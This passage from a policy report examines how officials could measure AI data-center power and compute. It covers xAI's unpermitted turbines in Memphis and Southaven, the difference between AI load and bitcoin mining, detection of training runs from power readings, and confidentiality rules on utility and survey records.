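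*Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) gives a much lower figure from the research firm Enverus, which expects on-site generation to serve 22.5 GW of new US data center demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the capacity added. Goldman Sachs forecast a similar share, between a quarter and a third of added demand, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). Thomas counts generators, including spares, while Enverus counts demand, but the gap is too large for spares to explain. Many of the planned projects will probably be finished late or never built. Even if the lower forecasts are right, utility meters could miss part or all of the load at a large share of new US sites.

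### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and which now operates as SpaceXAI, used on-site turbines to open two of the world's largest AI clusters. It announced the first, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024 and soon began installing gas turbines, which residents noticed. In August, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked the county health department for the site's air permits, and the department had none, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that xAI had built a gas main to supply the turbines.

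In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. SELC's aerial photographs from April showed 35. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running, so SELC commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 running. After the NAACP threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the turbines not in its application, and the county approved the other 15 in July.

The Greater Memphis Chamber described those 15 as "secondary emergency backup". But according to SELC, the permit xAI had applied for would let them run around the clock. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) says that by the end of the summer they were powering Colossus 1 together with the grid. An official who relied on the Chamber's description would have left them out of the energy balance.

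### The move to Southaven

The electric utility's records contained little about the second cluster, Colossus 2. In May 2025, Memphis Light, Gas and Water said it had discussed up to 1.1 GW with xAI but had not received a final request. In July, an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data center but across the state line.

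On July 25, xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it would bring in temporary turbines while seeking a permit for permanent ones. Four days later, the regulator replied that the temporary turbines needed no permit if they stayed on their trailers and were removed within 12 months. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* reports that, according to the plaintiffs, these "mobile" units are each about 100 feet long and weigh more than 200,000 pounds.

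The first turbines arrived on August 1, 2025. SELC dates the first public sign of them to November, when neighbors complained about the noise. The number then grew quickly:

| Date | Temporary turbines on site | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | Aerial photographs |
| February 9, 2026 | 27 | Satellite photograph |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | Satellite photograph |
| May 2, 2026 | 46 | Statement by the regulator |
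| June 2026 | 57 | News report |
| July 14, 2026 | 59 | News report on the regulator's emails |
| July 30, 2026 | 69 | State order |

The first two counts come from the NAACP's notice and the third from its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The next two come from Mississippi Today's *xAI now has 46 gas turbines without air permits* (2026) and Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The count of 59 comes from Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026). The last comes from Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026), which adds that xAI had increased the number without telling the state in advance. The regulator had said xAI didn't have to.

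In March 2026, the state permitted 41 permanent turbines for a 1.2 GW plant at the same address, but supply problems delayed them. The July order therefore let 13 of the temporary turbines stay beyond 12 months and set July 14, 2027, as the last retirement date. By the end of August, xAI said it had shut down 11, according to *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (Bennett, 2026).

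On October 30, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI and found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. In November, the state's permit board upheld the permit for the permanent plant (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

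### Did permits and images fill the gap?

Air permits did not reveal this on-site generation. Colossus 1 ran for about a year without one. In Southaven, there was no permit to find until March 2026, and that one covered 41 generators that xAI had yet to install. An official who searched under xAI's name or in Tennessee could have missed it too, because it is a Mississippi permit held by MZX Tech.

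Overhead photographs worked much better. They showed the number of turbines, and even the models, because the smaller SMT-130 has a round exhaust stack and the larger TM2500 has a rectangular one. But someone has to decide to take the photographs, and the earliest one in the NAACP's notice dates from three months after the first turbines arrived.

The megawatt figures came from emails between the regulator and xAI's consultant, which lawyers obtained through public records requests. In September 2025, the consultant put the first 18 turbines at 400.5 MW, but later figures for the same turbines add up to 354 MW. The NAACP used the lower ratings to calculate a total of at least 495 MW for 27 turbines. At the higher ratings, the total would be 566 MW.

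Neither total measures the load. A thermal image from October 31, 2025 shows at least nine of the 18 turbines running, and those nine could have produced about 183 MW at the higher ratings, less than half of the installed capacity. A hot stack shows that a turbine is on, but not how much power it is producing. A few days after the image was taken, the consultant described all the units as operating. Both accounts could be true if xAI ran the turbines in rotation. In early 2026, reporters confirmed that more than a dozen of the 27 turbines were running, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*.

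The estimates were still good enough to test a public claim. On January 17, 2026, Musk called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster and said it was already operational. Turbines rated at no more than 566 MW couldn't have supplied a gigawatt on their own, so either the grid supplied the rest or the gigawatt figure included capacity that wasn't yet running.

By July, the 69 turbines could have supported about 900 MW of IT power, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 946 MW for November. This assumes that they were on average as large as the first 27, for a total of about 1,265 MW, and that the site had a peak PUE of 1.4 and kept no turbines as spares. The match is weak evidence, since the later turbines may have been larger or smaller and the turbines could also have supplied other xAI buildings.

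Permit files may become more complete. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable and temporary turbines need permits, according to SELC. If the courts enforce that view, operators will have to apply before the turbines arrive. Until then, an official should ask the air regulator for its correspondence as well as its permits. In Mississippi, xAI discussed a 1.2 GW plant with the regulator in the summer of 2025, months before the permit. In Memphis, SELC (2025) found a consultant's plan for modeling the second site's emissions before xAI had applied for a permit there.

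### Why generator ratings overstate the load

Nameplate capacity is the sum of the generators' rated outputs. A site without a grid connection needs more of it than its peak load, because turbines break down and need maintenance. If all the units are the same size:

largest load = (number of units − spares) × rating of one unit

For a site with a peak facility load of 200 MW, the overstatement depends on the size of the units as well as the number of spares:

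| Turbine rating | Spares | Turbines installed | Nameplate capacity | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 1 | 9 | 225 MW | 13% |
| 25 MW | 2 | 10 | 250 MW | 25% |
| 50 MW | 1 | 5 | 250 MW | 25% |
| 50 MW | 2 | 6 | 300 MW | 50% |

One or two spares barely reduce usable capacity at a plant with dozens of turbines. The permanent Southaven plant will have 41 turbines averaging about 29 MW each, so keeping two as spares would reduce its usable capacity by only 5%. But an operator with that many turbines would probably want more than two spares. If each turbine is out of service 5% of the time, two will be down on an average day, and more on some days.

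Heat adds to the margin because gas turbines, which manufacturers rate at 15°C, produce less power in hot weather, when the cooling system needs the most. A grid connection reduces the margin because the grid can replace the spare turbines as backup. The operator can then run every turbine and also import power, so the load may exceed the turbines' nameplate capacity.

### Other records that remain

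| Record | Threshold | Timing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine air permit | Varies by state; major federal review from 250 tons of a pollutant a year in the Southaven case | Before construction, if the operator applies | Units that a regulator exempts |
| EIA's generator survey, Form 860 | 1 MW of generators at a site with a grid connection | Monthly updates, with full results in the following year | Sites with no grid connection |
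| EIA's output and fuel survey, Form 923 | Same | Same | Same |
| Interstate pipeline postings | None in megawatts | Daily | Gas from local or in-state pipelines |
| Equipment orders | None | Often years before operation | Private contracts |

As with diesel generators, the same emissions limit can correspond to very different amounts of power. Based on the NAACP's figures, the 27 temporary turbines could emit about 3.5 tons of nitrogen oxides a year per megawatt, and the permanent plant about 0.35. At those rates, a fleet like the temporary one would reach 250 tons a year at around 70 MW, and one like the permanent plant at around 700 MW. Plants that emit less usually still need a minor permit. Cleanview finds that air permits often list turbine models and capacities that press releases omit.

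EIA publishes its generator survey data for each plant, whereas its proposed data center survey would produce only totals. An official can add an on-site plant's output, reported on Form 923, to the utility's sales to get the site's total energy use. But a plant that feeds only a data center and has no grid connection doesn't have to file.

Gas deliveries can provide an estimate of the power that grid records miss. A turbine plant that converts 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity needs about 23,400 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas a day for every 100 MW. If a pipeline delivers 46,800 MMBtu a day to such a plant, the plant is producing about 200 MW on average. At 40% efficiency, the same gas would yield 229 MW, so the estimate again depends on the turbine model. Federal rules require interstate pipelines to post the volumes scheduled at their delivery points. A plant on a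 local utility's pipes won't appear separately in those postings, but the utility will have a gas meter. Where one company sells both gas and electricity, as in Memphis, its gas bills could show the power that its electric meter missed.

Equipment orders give the earliest warning of on-site generation. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) tracks 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power equipment, more than three times the demand that Enverus expects such equipment to serve by 2030. An order is a stronger commitment than an announcement, but the turbine may not stay at one site. The trailer-mounted units in Southaven can move to another cluster once the permanent ones replace them, so officials who track turbines by serial number are less likely to count the same megawatts twice.

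## How can AI load be told apart from cryptocurrency mining and other computing?

Even a complete record of a site's power, from the grid and from its own turbines, does not show what kind of computing the power supports. An official who assumed the site ran GB200s would convert 100 MW of IT power into about 121,000 H100-equivalents whether the halls held GPUs, a bank's databases or bitcoin mining machines. The official couldn't use NERC's register to tell these apart, because its definition of computing load covers all three.

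Mistaking bitcoin mines for AI clusters causes the largest error. Mining machines repeat one calculation trillions of times a second, competing to add the next batch of transactions to the bitcoin ledger and earn new coins. Their chips can't do anything else, so a mine has no H100-equivalents, however much power it draws.

### How much data center electricity goes to AI

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a Berkeley Lab study by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), forecasts in its main scenario that AI servers will use 55% of US data center electricity in 2030. Two of its other scenarios give 53% and 59%. These shares count only the servers. Cooling and electrical losses, which the researchers expect to add 13.6% at AI facilities, would raise the 55% to about 62%. The data center totals exclude cryptocurrency mines.

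AI's share was much smaller in 2024. Smith and colleagues counted 4.2 million servers with GPUs or similar chips among the 30.9 million servers in US data centers. If those 4.2 million drew 950 W on average, the figure for servers with custom AI chips, they used about 35 million MWh, or 18% of the 192 million MWh total. This is a rough estimate, because servers with eight GPUs drew more than 950 W and servers with two drew less.

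Researchers don't agree on the total either. Berkeley Lab's growth rate implies about 234 million MWh for 2025, while Canary Media reports an estimate of nearly 313 million, a third more.

A national share can't be applied to a single campus, where the AI share could be anything from zero to 100%. For a mixed site, the compute formula needs another factor:

compute = IT power × AI share of IT power × compute per megawatt

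Suppose a campus has 100 MW of IT power, with 40 MW used by GB200s and 60 MW by ordinary servers. The campus has about 48,000 H100-equivalents, but an official who assumed the whole load was AI would estimate 121,000, which is 2.5 times too high. Mistaking Huawei's chips for GB200s would cause an equally large error. If AI made up 10% of the load, the estimate would be ten times too high.

Researchers usually identify what a site is for from sources other than its metered power use. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues identified 403 very large data centers from commercial facility lists, checked them against satellite images and excluded cryptocurrency mines. This method sorts buildings by type, but it doesn't show the mix of AI and other servers inside a cloud company's data center.

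### From mining bitcoin to hosting AI

Bitcoin miners already have the grid connections that AI companies can wait years for, and mining has become much less profitable. Core Scientific, one of the large American miners, had revenue of $12.3 million from its own mining in the third quarter of 2026, down 79% from a year earlier, and made a gross loss on it. Chowdhary (2026), in *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*, reports that the company will stop mining by the end of the year and that IREN aims to have largely finished its own transition by then.

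Chowdhary writes that the miners' buildings and cooling systems are also worth more to AI tenants, but these need far more work than the grid connection does. Many mines are sheds or containers where fans blow outside air over the machines. They need only a modest internet connection, and if the power fails they lose only the current calculation. GPUs in dense racks need liquid cooling and fast links to each other, and their owners usually want at least some backup power.

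A state construction filing for Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, lists $110 million for fitting out one existing building of about 27,700 square feet, or about $4,000 per square foot. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) projects that the building will add 20 MW of IT power, so the work costs about $5.5 million per megawatt, excluding chips.

The tenant at Denton is CoreWeave, a cloud company that has contracted for 260 MW there. Epoch AI used satellite images and company statements to date the conversion:

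| Date | IT power used for AI | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 MW | 0 |
| May 2025 | 8 MW | 8,000 |
| December 2025 | 67 MW | 65,000 |
| March 2026 | 131 MW | 126,000 |
| July 2026 | 262 MW | 253,000 |

An official who assumed in December 2025 that CoreWeave's running cluster was 260 MW would have estimated about 251,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times too many. By July, the same assumption would have been right. Epoch AI estimated the figures in the compute column by assuming the site uses Nvidia's B200, not by counting chips.

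Core Scientific's company-wide AI capacity depends on whether an official counts the megawatts leased, energized or billed. In March 2026, the company said it had energized about 350 MW of the roughly 590 MW it was building for CoreWeave at several sites. But customers were paying for less than 200 MW, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The billed figure rose to 243 MW in May and 485 MW at the end of September. In July, Core Scientific (2026) announced that an agreement with the chip company AMD had raised the total under lease to about 1,100 MW. The first AMD capacity isn't due until 2027.

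Billed megawatts are the best of these figures for estimating compute, because a tenant has accepted the hall and is paying for it. However, the tenant may not have filled the hall with chips.

Revenue is a worse guide to how a company divides its electricity between mining and AI. Mining brought in only 7.5% of Core Scientific's revenue in the third quarter, but nearly half of the mining machines it had in January were still running at the end of September. Mining earns much less per megawatt than AI hosting, so its share of the electricity was probably well above 7.5%. IREN's mining revenue fell 58% in one quarter, to $28 million, while its AI cloud revenue nearly tripled to about $200 million, but those figures don't show how many megawatts had moved from mining to AI.

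### The same contract at five stages

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a cryptocurrency mine with 300 MW of contracted capacity converts it to run AI on GB200s. The converted site has a peak PUE of 1.2.

| State of the site | Contracted capacity | Highest metered demand | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining at full power | 300 MW | 300 MW | 0 |
| Closed for rebuilding | 300 MW | 5 MW | 0 |
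| New halls finished, no chips yet | 300 MW | 10 MW | 0 |
| Half AI, half mining | 300 MW | 300 MW | 151,000 |
| All AI | 300 MW | 300 MW | 303,000 |

The contract is the same in all five rows. Meter readings rule out a large cluster in the second and third rows, but they can't distinguish the other three from one another. The empty stages can last a long time. In May 2026, Core Scientific was converting its mine in Pecos, Texas, and its chief executive thought the site could be ready for service within 12 months, according to MarketBeat (2026).

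An official who treats the working mine as an AI site would count 303,000 H100-equivalents that don't exist. If the site has been converted and the official relies on an old record that lists it as a mine, the official would miss a cluster three times as large as Colossus 1 was in September 2024, which is a worse mistake for a registry meant to find large clusters.

### Texas's register of mines

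Texas's *S.B. No. 1929*, which became law in 2023, requires large cryptocurrency mines in ERCOT's region to register as "large flexible loads". The American Public Power Association explains that mines count as flexible because they can quickly change their power use when wholesale prices move.

The details are in the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114*, from November 2024. An operator must register a mine if the site's total load is above 75 MW and the operator can choose to interrupt at least 10% of its peak demand. Older mines are included, and had to register by February 2025. For each site, the operator files:

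- the address, the property owner and the meter's identification number
- the floor area, and whether the structures are fixed or movable, open or enclosed
- the percentage of the load that the operator can interrupt
- the previous year's peak demand and total energy use
- the expected peak demand for each of the next five years

Few other records combine actual peak demand and annual energy for one named site, but the register doesn't show how much of the load is mining. Satoshi Energy, a company that commented on the draft, wanted a way to determine this and an exemption for sites where mining used less than half of the power. The Public Utility Commission of Texas refused both because the statute covers any facility that adds transactions to a cryptocurrency ledger. A 100 MW site with 90 MW of AI and 10 MW of interruptible mining would therefore be in the register as a 100 MW mine, and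 an official who excluded every registered mine from the search for AI clusters would miss it.

The commission also dropped a draft question about on-site backup generation, to keep the filing close to the statute and reduce the work for operators. The answers would have helped spot conversions, since a mine has little use for backup power.

An operator that converts a mine doesn't have to report what replaced it and can let the registration lapse. Registrations expire each March unless the operator renews them, and the commission's staff must give ERCOT a list of the lapsed ones by the following January. A lapse could mean that the operator closed the mine, converted it or missed the deadline. An official can check by asking the utility for the site's current demand. If the site still draws 200 MW, someone is probably using the connection for another kind of computing. A steep fall in the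 interruptible percentage between two filings would be an earlier clue to a conversion.

### The 2024 mining survey

There is no federal equivalent, because EIA's attempt to survey cryptocurrency mines failed within five weeks. On January 26, 2024, the White House budget office gave emergency approval for a survey of the mines' locations and energy use. According to the Sierra Club, EIA wanted the information to help prevent outages and price spikes in extreme weather the next winter. The survey was mandatory and covered 82 companies (Rowe, 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*).

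The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on February 22. They objected to what they called "contrived and self-inflicted urgency" and to invasive questions, according to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024). A federal court blocked the survey for 14 days, and the two sides settled on March 1. Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle* reports that EIA would destroy the answers it had received and go through public notice and comment before surveying miners again.

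The settlement allows EIA to try again through the normal approval process. The Sierra Club points out that the agency already had the authority to collect this information and needed emergency approval only to do it faster. EIA has since moved more cautiously. Its head, Tristan Abbey, told Reuters in March 2026 that the agency would phase in the data center pilots, Kearney reported.

The lost survey would have been a useful baseline for an AI registry. It would have listed large American cryptocurrency mines in early 2024, before Denton and many other sites began to change. With that list, an official could now ask what each site does with its power.

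### Price response

Different uses of computing should produce different patterns of demand:

| | Bitcoin mine | AI training | AI inference | Ordinary cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From second to second | Steady | Swings about once a second | Irregular | Mostly steady |
| Over a day | Flat | Flat while a training run lasts | Follows users | Follows users |
| When electricity is expensive | Often shuts down | Usually keeps running | Usually keeps running | Usually keeps running |

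Mines are easiest to recognize when electricity is expensive, because they stop when power costs more than the coins are worth. In Texas, large mines also have a reason to shut down at the grid's peak in each month from June to September, because large customers' transmission charges depend on their demand at those times. The commission's definition of interruptible load, based partly on how mines had behaved, includes shutting down for those four peaks. An official with a site's interval meter readings could check whether its demand dropped each time. The commission is due to revise transmission charges by the end of 2026, which could change the incentive to shut down.

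AI sites are becoming more flexible too, partly because Senate Bill 6 introduced emergency cuts and paid reductions for large loads. A drop in demand on a hot August afternoon is therefore weaker evidence of mining than it was a few years ago.

How often and how completely a site shuts down should remain informative for longer. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Denton's 262 MW at $9.9 billion. Spread over five years, the working life that Smith and colleagues assume for AI servers, that is about $860 for every megawatt-hour the IT equipment could use. Wholesale electricity usually costs well under $100 per megawatt-hour, so an AI company has little reason to idle its chips over an ordinary price spike. A site whose demand falls almost to zero dozens of times a year is probably a mine, but one that cuts its demand by a quarter in an emergency could be either a mine or an AI data center.

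Load factor, the ratio of average to peak demand, is a poor way to tell AI load from cryptocurrency mining. A mine that ran at full power all year except for 500 hours when electricity was expensive would have a load factor of 94%. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) assumes 90% for data centers in general, but real load factors can be much lower. In *Powering the Future of AI* (2026), they stayed above 67% in half-hourly readings from 87 British data centers and above 52% in profiles from very large Texas sites, which had stronger daily and seasonal swings. The paper groups the British sites by voltage, not by use, so its figures can't show what is typical of AI.

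### The rhythm of a training run

Training has a more distinctive pattern. Thousands of chips compute together, pausing about once a second to exchange results, and their power draw falls by around 30% during each pause. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. They tested it on simulated power readings for a whole facility, where the main workload was either training or inference. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of inference cases.

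The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, it found only a third of the training runs. Utilities commonly bill large customers on 15-minute averages, each of which would smooth out about 900 cycles. An official would therefore need a separate meter rather than ordinary billing records. The disturbance recorders in NERC's draft standards might also be fast enough, if the owner kept them running continuously.

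A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site running only inference, which is too many for constant monitoring. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results over a whole day, which reduced false alarms to roughly one per thousand days. The combined test detected at least 87% of training runs within a day, even when the simulated operator tried to disguise them.

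Measurements closer to the chips have also given high accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues cite work by Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables and separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2% using sensors on the chips, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised workloads. Both methods require access to the servers, which a utility doesn't have.

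The facility-level result is promising but still needs a test at a real data center. Companies don't share recordings of their data centers' power draw, so the researchers based the simulated training on published measurements and built their own model of inference. The detector looks for a regular cycle in power draw, so it could mistake some scientific computing, large batches of inference, and certain power controller faults for training. Equipment that smooths a site's load to protect the grid could also weaken the signal, in which case the meter would have to sit between that equipment and the chips.

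The study didn't test the detector on cryptocurrency mines. Mining machines work independently, so their power draw shouldn't rise and fall together, but an official would want recordings from real mines before relying on that assumption.

A method that detects training would miss most AI load anyway. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take 20% in 2030, with inference taking the rest. Inference load rises and falls with user activity through the day, as the load from email and online shopping does, so the daily curve doesn't separate it from ordinary cloud computing. In the Berkeley Lab model, inference servers are also assumed to be about as busy as conventional servers in company data centers, reaching 20% of their maximum by 2030, compared with 80% for training servers.

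That gap also affects estimates of size. In the model, idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power. If busy servers drew their full rated power, a training cluster would average 84% of its rated power and an identical inference cluster only 36%. An official who judged size by annual energy use would think the inference cluster was less than half as large as the training cluster. The low utilization of inference servers is an estimate from industry experts, and Smith and colleagues found no measurements to confirm it.

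### Buildings, cooling and backup power

Construction records and satellite images are better than meter readings for tracking a site's conversion from mining to AI. In February 2026, images of Denton showed three buildings largely complete, one hall with most of its equipment in place and the others still under construction. A week later, the company told investors that the northern part was running at 90 MW and the southern part at 41 MW. A single meter for the whole campus could not have shown that split, and its total would have included any remaining mining.

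New cooling equipment is especially useful because an analyst can count it building by building. The analyst could then use Epoch AI's method to estimate IT power from the cooling units at the converted halls alone, leaving out the sheds where fans still cool mining machines. This approach would work less well at a mine that already used liquid cooling.

A new row of diesel generators at a cryptocurrency mine, or an air permit for them, is also good evidence of conversion, because a miner gains little from paying for engines that may run only a few hours a year. A site without generators may also have been converted, since some of the largest AI sites have little diesel backup for their size.

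Power density helps distinguish AI from ordinary cloud computing. The next building at Denton should have 20 MW of IT power in 27,700 square feet, or about 720 W per square foot, while ordinary data halls often have 100 to 300 W per square foot. Cryptocurrency mines can be as dense as AI halls, so an official would also have to check the cooling and backup power.

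## Who is allowed to see the records?

Anyone can look at a satellite image or a published air permit, but utilities, grid operators and statistics agencies keep many of the more precise records confidential. An AI regulator has to ask whether the public may see a record, whether another government agency may see it, and whether that agency may use it to enforce a different law. The answers often differ. Texas's utility commission can obtain meter readings that a newspaper can't. EIA may let a researcher study individual survey answers, but nobody may use those answers to fine the company that gave them.

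### Utility customer records

Each state's rules generally bar utilities from releasing a customer's electricity use without the customer's permission. Utilities can usually publish totals that don't identify anyone. Under the 15/15 rule, a common test that began in California, a total must cover at least 15 customers, and none of them may account for more than 15% of it.

AI sites can fail this test because they are so large. Suppose a utility's 20 data centers together draw an average of 1,000 MW, and one campus accounts for 200 MW, or 20%, of that. The utility can't publish the total. It might be able to publish a total for the other 19, but this would leave out the site an AI regulator most wants to know about.

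A customer can waive the confidentiality of its utility records, so a law could require every operator that files a declaration to sign a release letting the utility send meter readings and contracted capacity directly to the registry. Releases would work for checking declared clusters but not for finding undeclared ones, whose owners have no reason to sign. To find those, the registry would need agreements with state commissions or a law that applies to utilities directly. Agreements would leave gaps, because many commissions have little authority over city-owned utilities such as Memphis Light, Gas and Water.

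### ERCOT's rules and Senate Bill 6

Grid operators have their own confidentiality rules. ERCOT's *Nodal Protocols* (2026) restrict disclosure of any information that contains or reveals a specific customer's metered demand, as well as customer details such as expected patterns of use, contract terms and billing records. Data on an electricity supplier's combined load lose this protection after 180 days, but the protocols set no expiry for data on a single customer's load.

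The 180-day rule could still expose some sites. After 180 days, ERCOT makes each supplier's load available by zone and 15-minute interval. If a supplier's only customer in a zone were a large data center, these figures would show the data center's load. ERCOT might then have to decide whether the customer's protection overrides the 180-day rule.

Load-flow cases, the computer models engineers use to study how power moves through the grid, don't count as protected customer or business information. They may include the estimated peak demand of any load, so they could give someone with access a rough figure for one site. ERCOT also stops treating a new power plant's county, fuel, capacity and expected opening date as confidential once the developer asks for a full study. A company that wanted to connect its own gas turbines to the grid could therefore reveal their size before outsiders learned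 the size of its data center.

ERCOT can share protected information with the state commission, the market monitor, FERC and NERC. According to its *PUCT Report* (2025), ERCOT doesn't have to notify the company that supplied the information before giving it to the state commission or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

An AI regulator isn't on that list. It could use an exception for disclosures required by a law or order, but ERCOT would have to notify the supplying company, assert confidentiality and seek a protective order limiting who could see the record. A company that disputed ERCOT's decision about what counts as protected would have 35 days to complain to the state commission, and ERCOT would have to withhold the record until the commission ruled. The regulator could also ask for the supplying company's written consent, but that company, which is often the utility rather than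 the data center, can refuse for any reason.

Senate Bill 6 gave ERCOT access to more records in 2025 but kept them from the public. Under the Texas Legislature's final text, the state's public records law doesn't cover customer-specific or competitively sensitive information that ERCOT obtains from utilities for transmission planning. A utility may share a customer's disclosure of similar requests only with the commission and ERCOT, so a federal registry couldn't get it through an agreement with the utility. The developer could still provide its own copy, because the restriction applies to the utility.

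### Critical infrastructure information

Federal law separately protects details that would help someone attack the grid. FERC's rules define critical energy infrastructure information as specific engineering, vulnerability or design details, but not a facility's general location. Federal, state and local authorities may not release this information under public records laws. FERC can share it with other federal agencies, and with outsiders who show a need and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

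A substation's wiring diagram would normally qualify for protection. A data center's peak demand last year probably wouldn't, since it describes a customer rather than a weak point in the grid. A registry would therefore get access more easily if it asked only for the transformers' total capacity instead of the whole engineering study.

ERCOT has a similar category, which includes detailed grid maps, exact coordinates and studies showing which failures would destabilize the system. After giving companies a chance to object, it may publish such material if it decides the public benefit outweighs the potential harm. Its rules have no such test for an individual customer's meter readings.

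### Answers to EIA's surveys

EIA's proposed data center survey, Form EIA-872, would come under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, according to Voltgrid News. When an agency promises confidentiality under this law, it may use identifiable answers only for statistics unless the respondent agrees otherwise. The law bars the agency from using them for regulation or law enforcement, or releasing them under the Freedom of Information Act. An employee who knowingly discloses an answer can face up to five years in prison.

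An AI regulator therefore couldn't get the forms through an agreement with EIA, and a subpoena to EIA should fail for the same reason. But the law protects only the answers given to EIA, so the regulator could ask the operator the same questions. Congress could set different terms for future surveys, but applying them to answers that companies had already given would break EIA's promise.

These limits conflict with what some of the survey's supporters want from it. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) called the data necessary to hold companies accountable, including for their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. National totals can't show whether one company kept its promise. The mandatory reports ARI wants Congress to introduce would have the same problem if EIA collected them under the same law.

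EIA's surveys of the power industry offer less protection. EIA tells power plant owners that other federal agencies may obtain their answers and use them for regulation or law enforcement. If EIA treats the new data center figures on Form 861 the same way, an AI regulator could get the utilities' numbers under an agreement, even though it couldn't get the operators' own answers.

### Trade secrets in public records law

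The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and states commonly have similar exemptions. In 2019 the US Supreme Court made the federal exemption easier to claim by dropping the requirement to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A data center's contracted capacity or the name of its tenant could easily qualify.

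The exemption limits what the public can see. It generally doesn't stop an agency from sharing a record with another agency or using it in an enforcement case.

Air permits are much more open because companies can't claim emission data as a trade secret under the Clean Air Act. A regulator needs the number and size of the engines to work out their emissions, so permits usually list both. Details that ERCOT keeps confidential about a site's diesel generators can therefore be public in the air regulator's files. Public records requests also produced the emails with the ratings of xAI's turbines in Southaven.

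### Nondisclosure agreements with local governments

Developers often ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) while they are still comparing sites. A communications adviser who works for developers says an NDA keeps competing towns from learning which properties a developer is considering, and protects the names of possible tenants, the financing and the engineering plans (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). Developers also argue that NDAs help them comply with insider trading rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*.

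Residents may learn of a project only after officials have negotiated tax breaks for it. An investigation in Louisiana found that dozens of elected officials had signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) for large projects, including data centers for Amazon and Meta. *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026) describes how such agreements hid the negotiations over one Louisiana project from nearby residents.

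Some of the largest builders have said they will stop using NDAs with local governments. Microsoft made this pledge in March 2026, Amazon in October, and OpenAI in November, though OpenAI kept narrow protections for confidential business information. These pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. Saxena cites an OpenAI project in Wisconsin, where two confidentiality agreements between OpenAI's partners and a state agency remain in place.

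An NDA is a weak barrier for a registry because a private contract can't override a subpoena or a law that requires disclosure. The developer can also release officials from it at any time, so it mainly delays disclosure. Local files from this stage mostly describe plans, so the registry would often get better evidence from later permits and the utility contract.

### The dispute over Europe's secrecy clause

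The EU collects installed IT power for each data center, but the public can't see it in the EU's database. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (European Commission, 2024) requires the Commission and member states to keep all information on individual data centers confidential. The Commission may publish only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole (Inside Energy & Environment, *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU*, 2024).

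Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026) traced the clause to industry lobbying. A December 2023 draft already limited the Commission to publishing the data in aggregate. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical wording that would also block freedom of information requests. The final text included that wording almost word for word. A year later, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep the figures for individual sites confidential.

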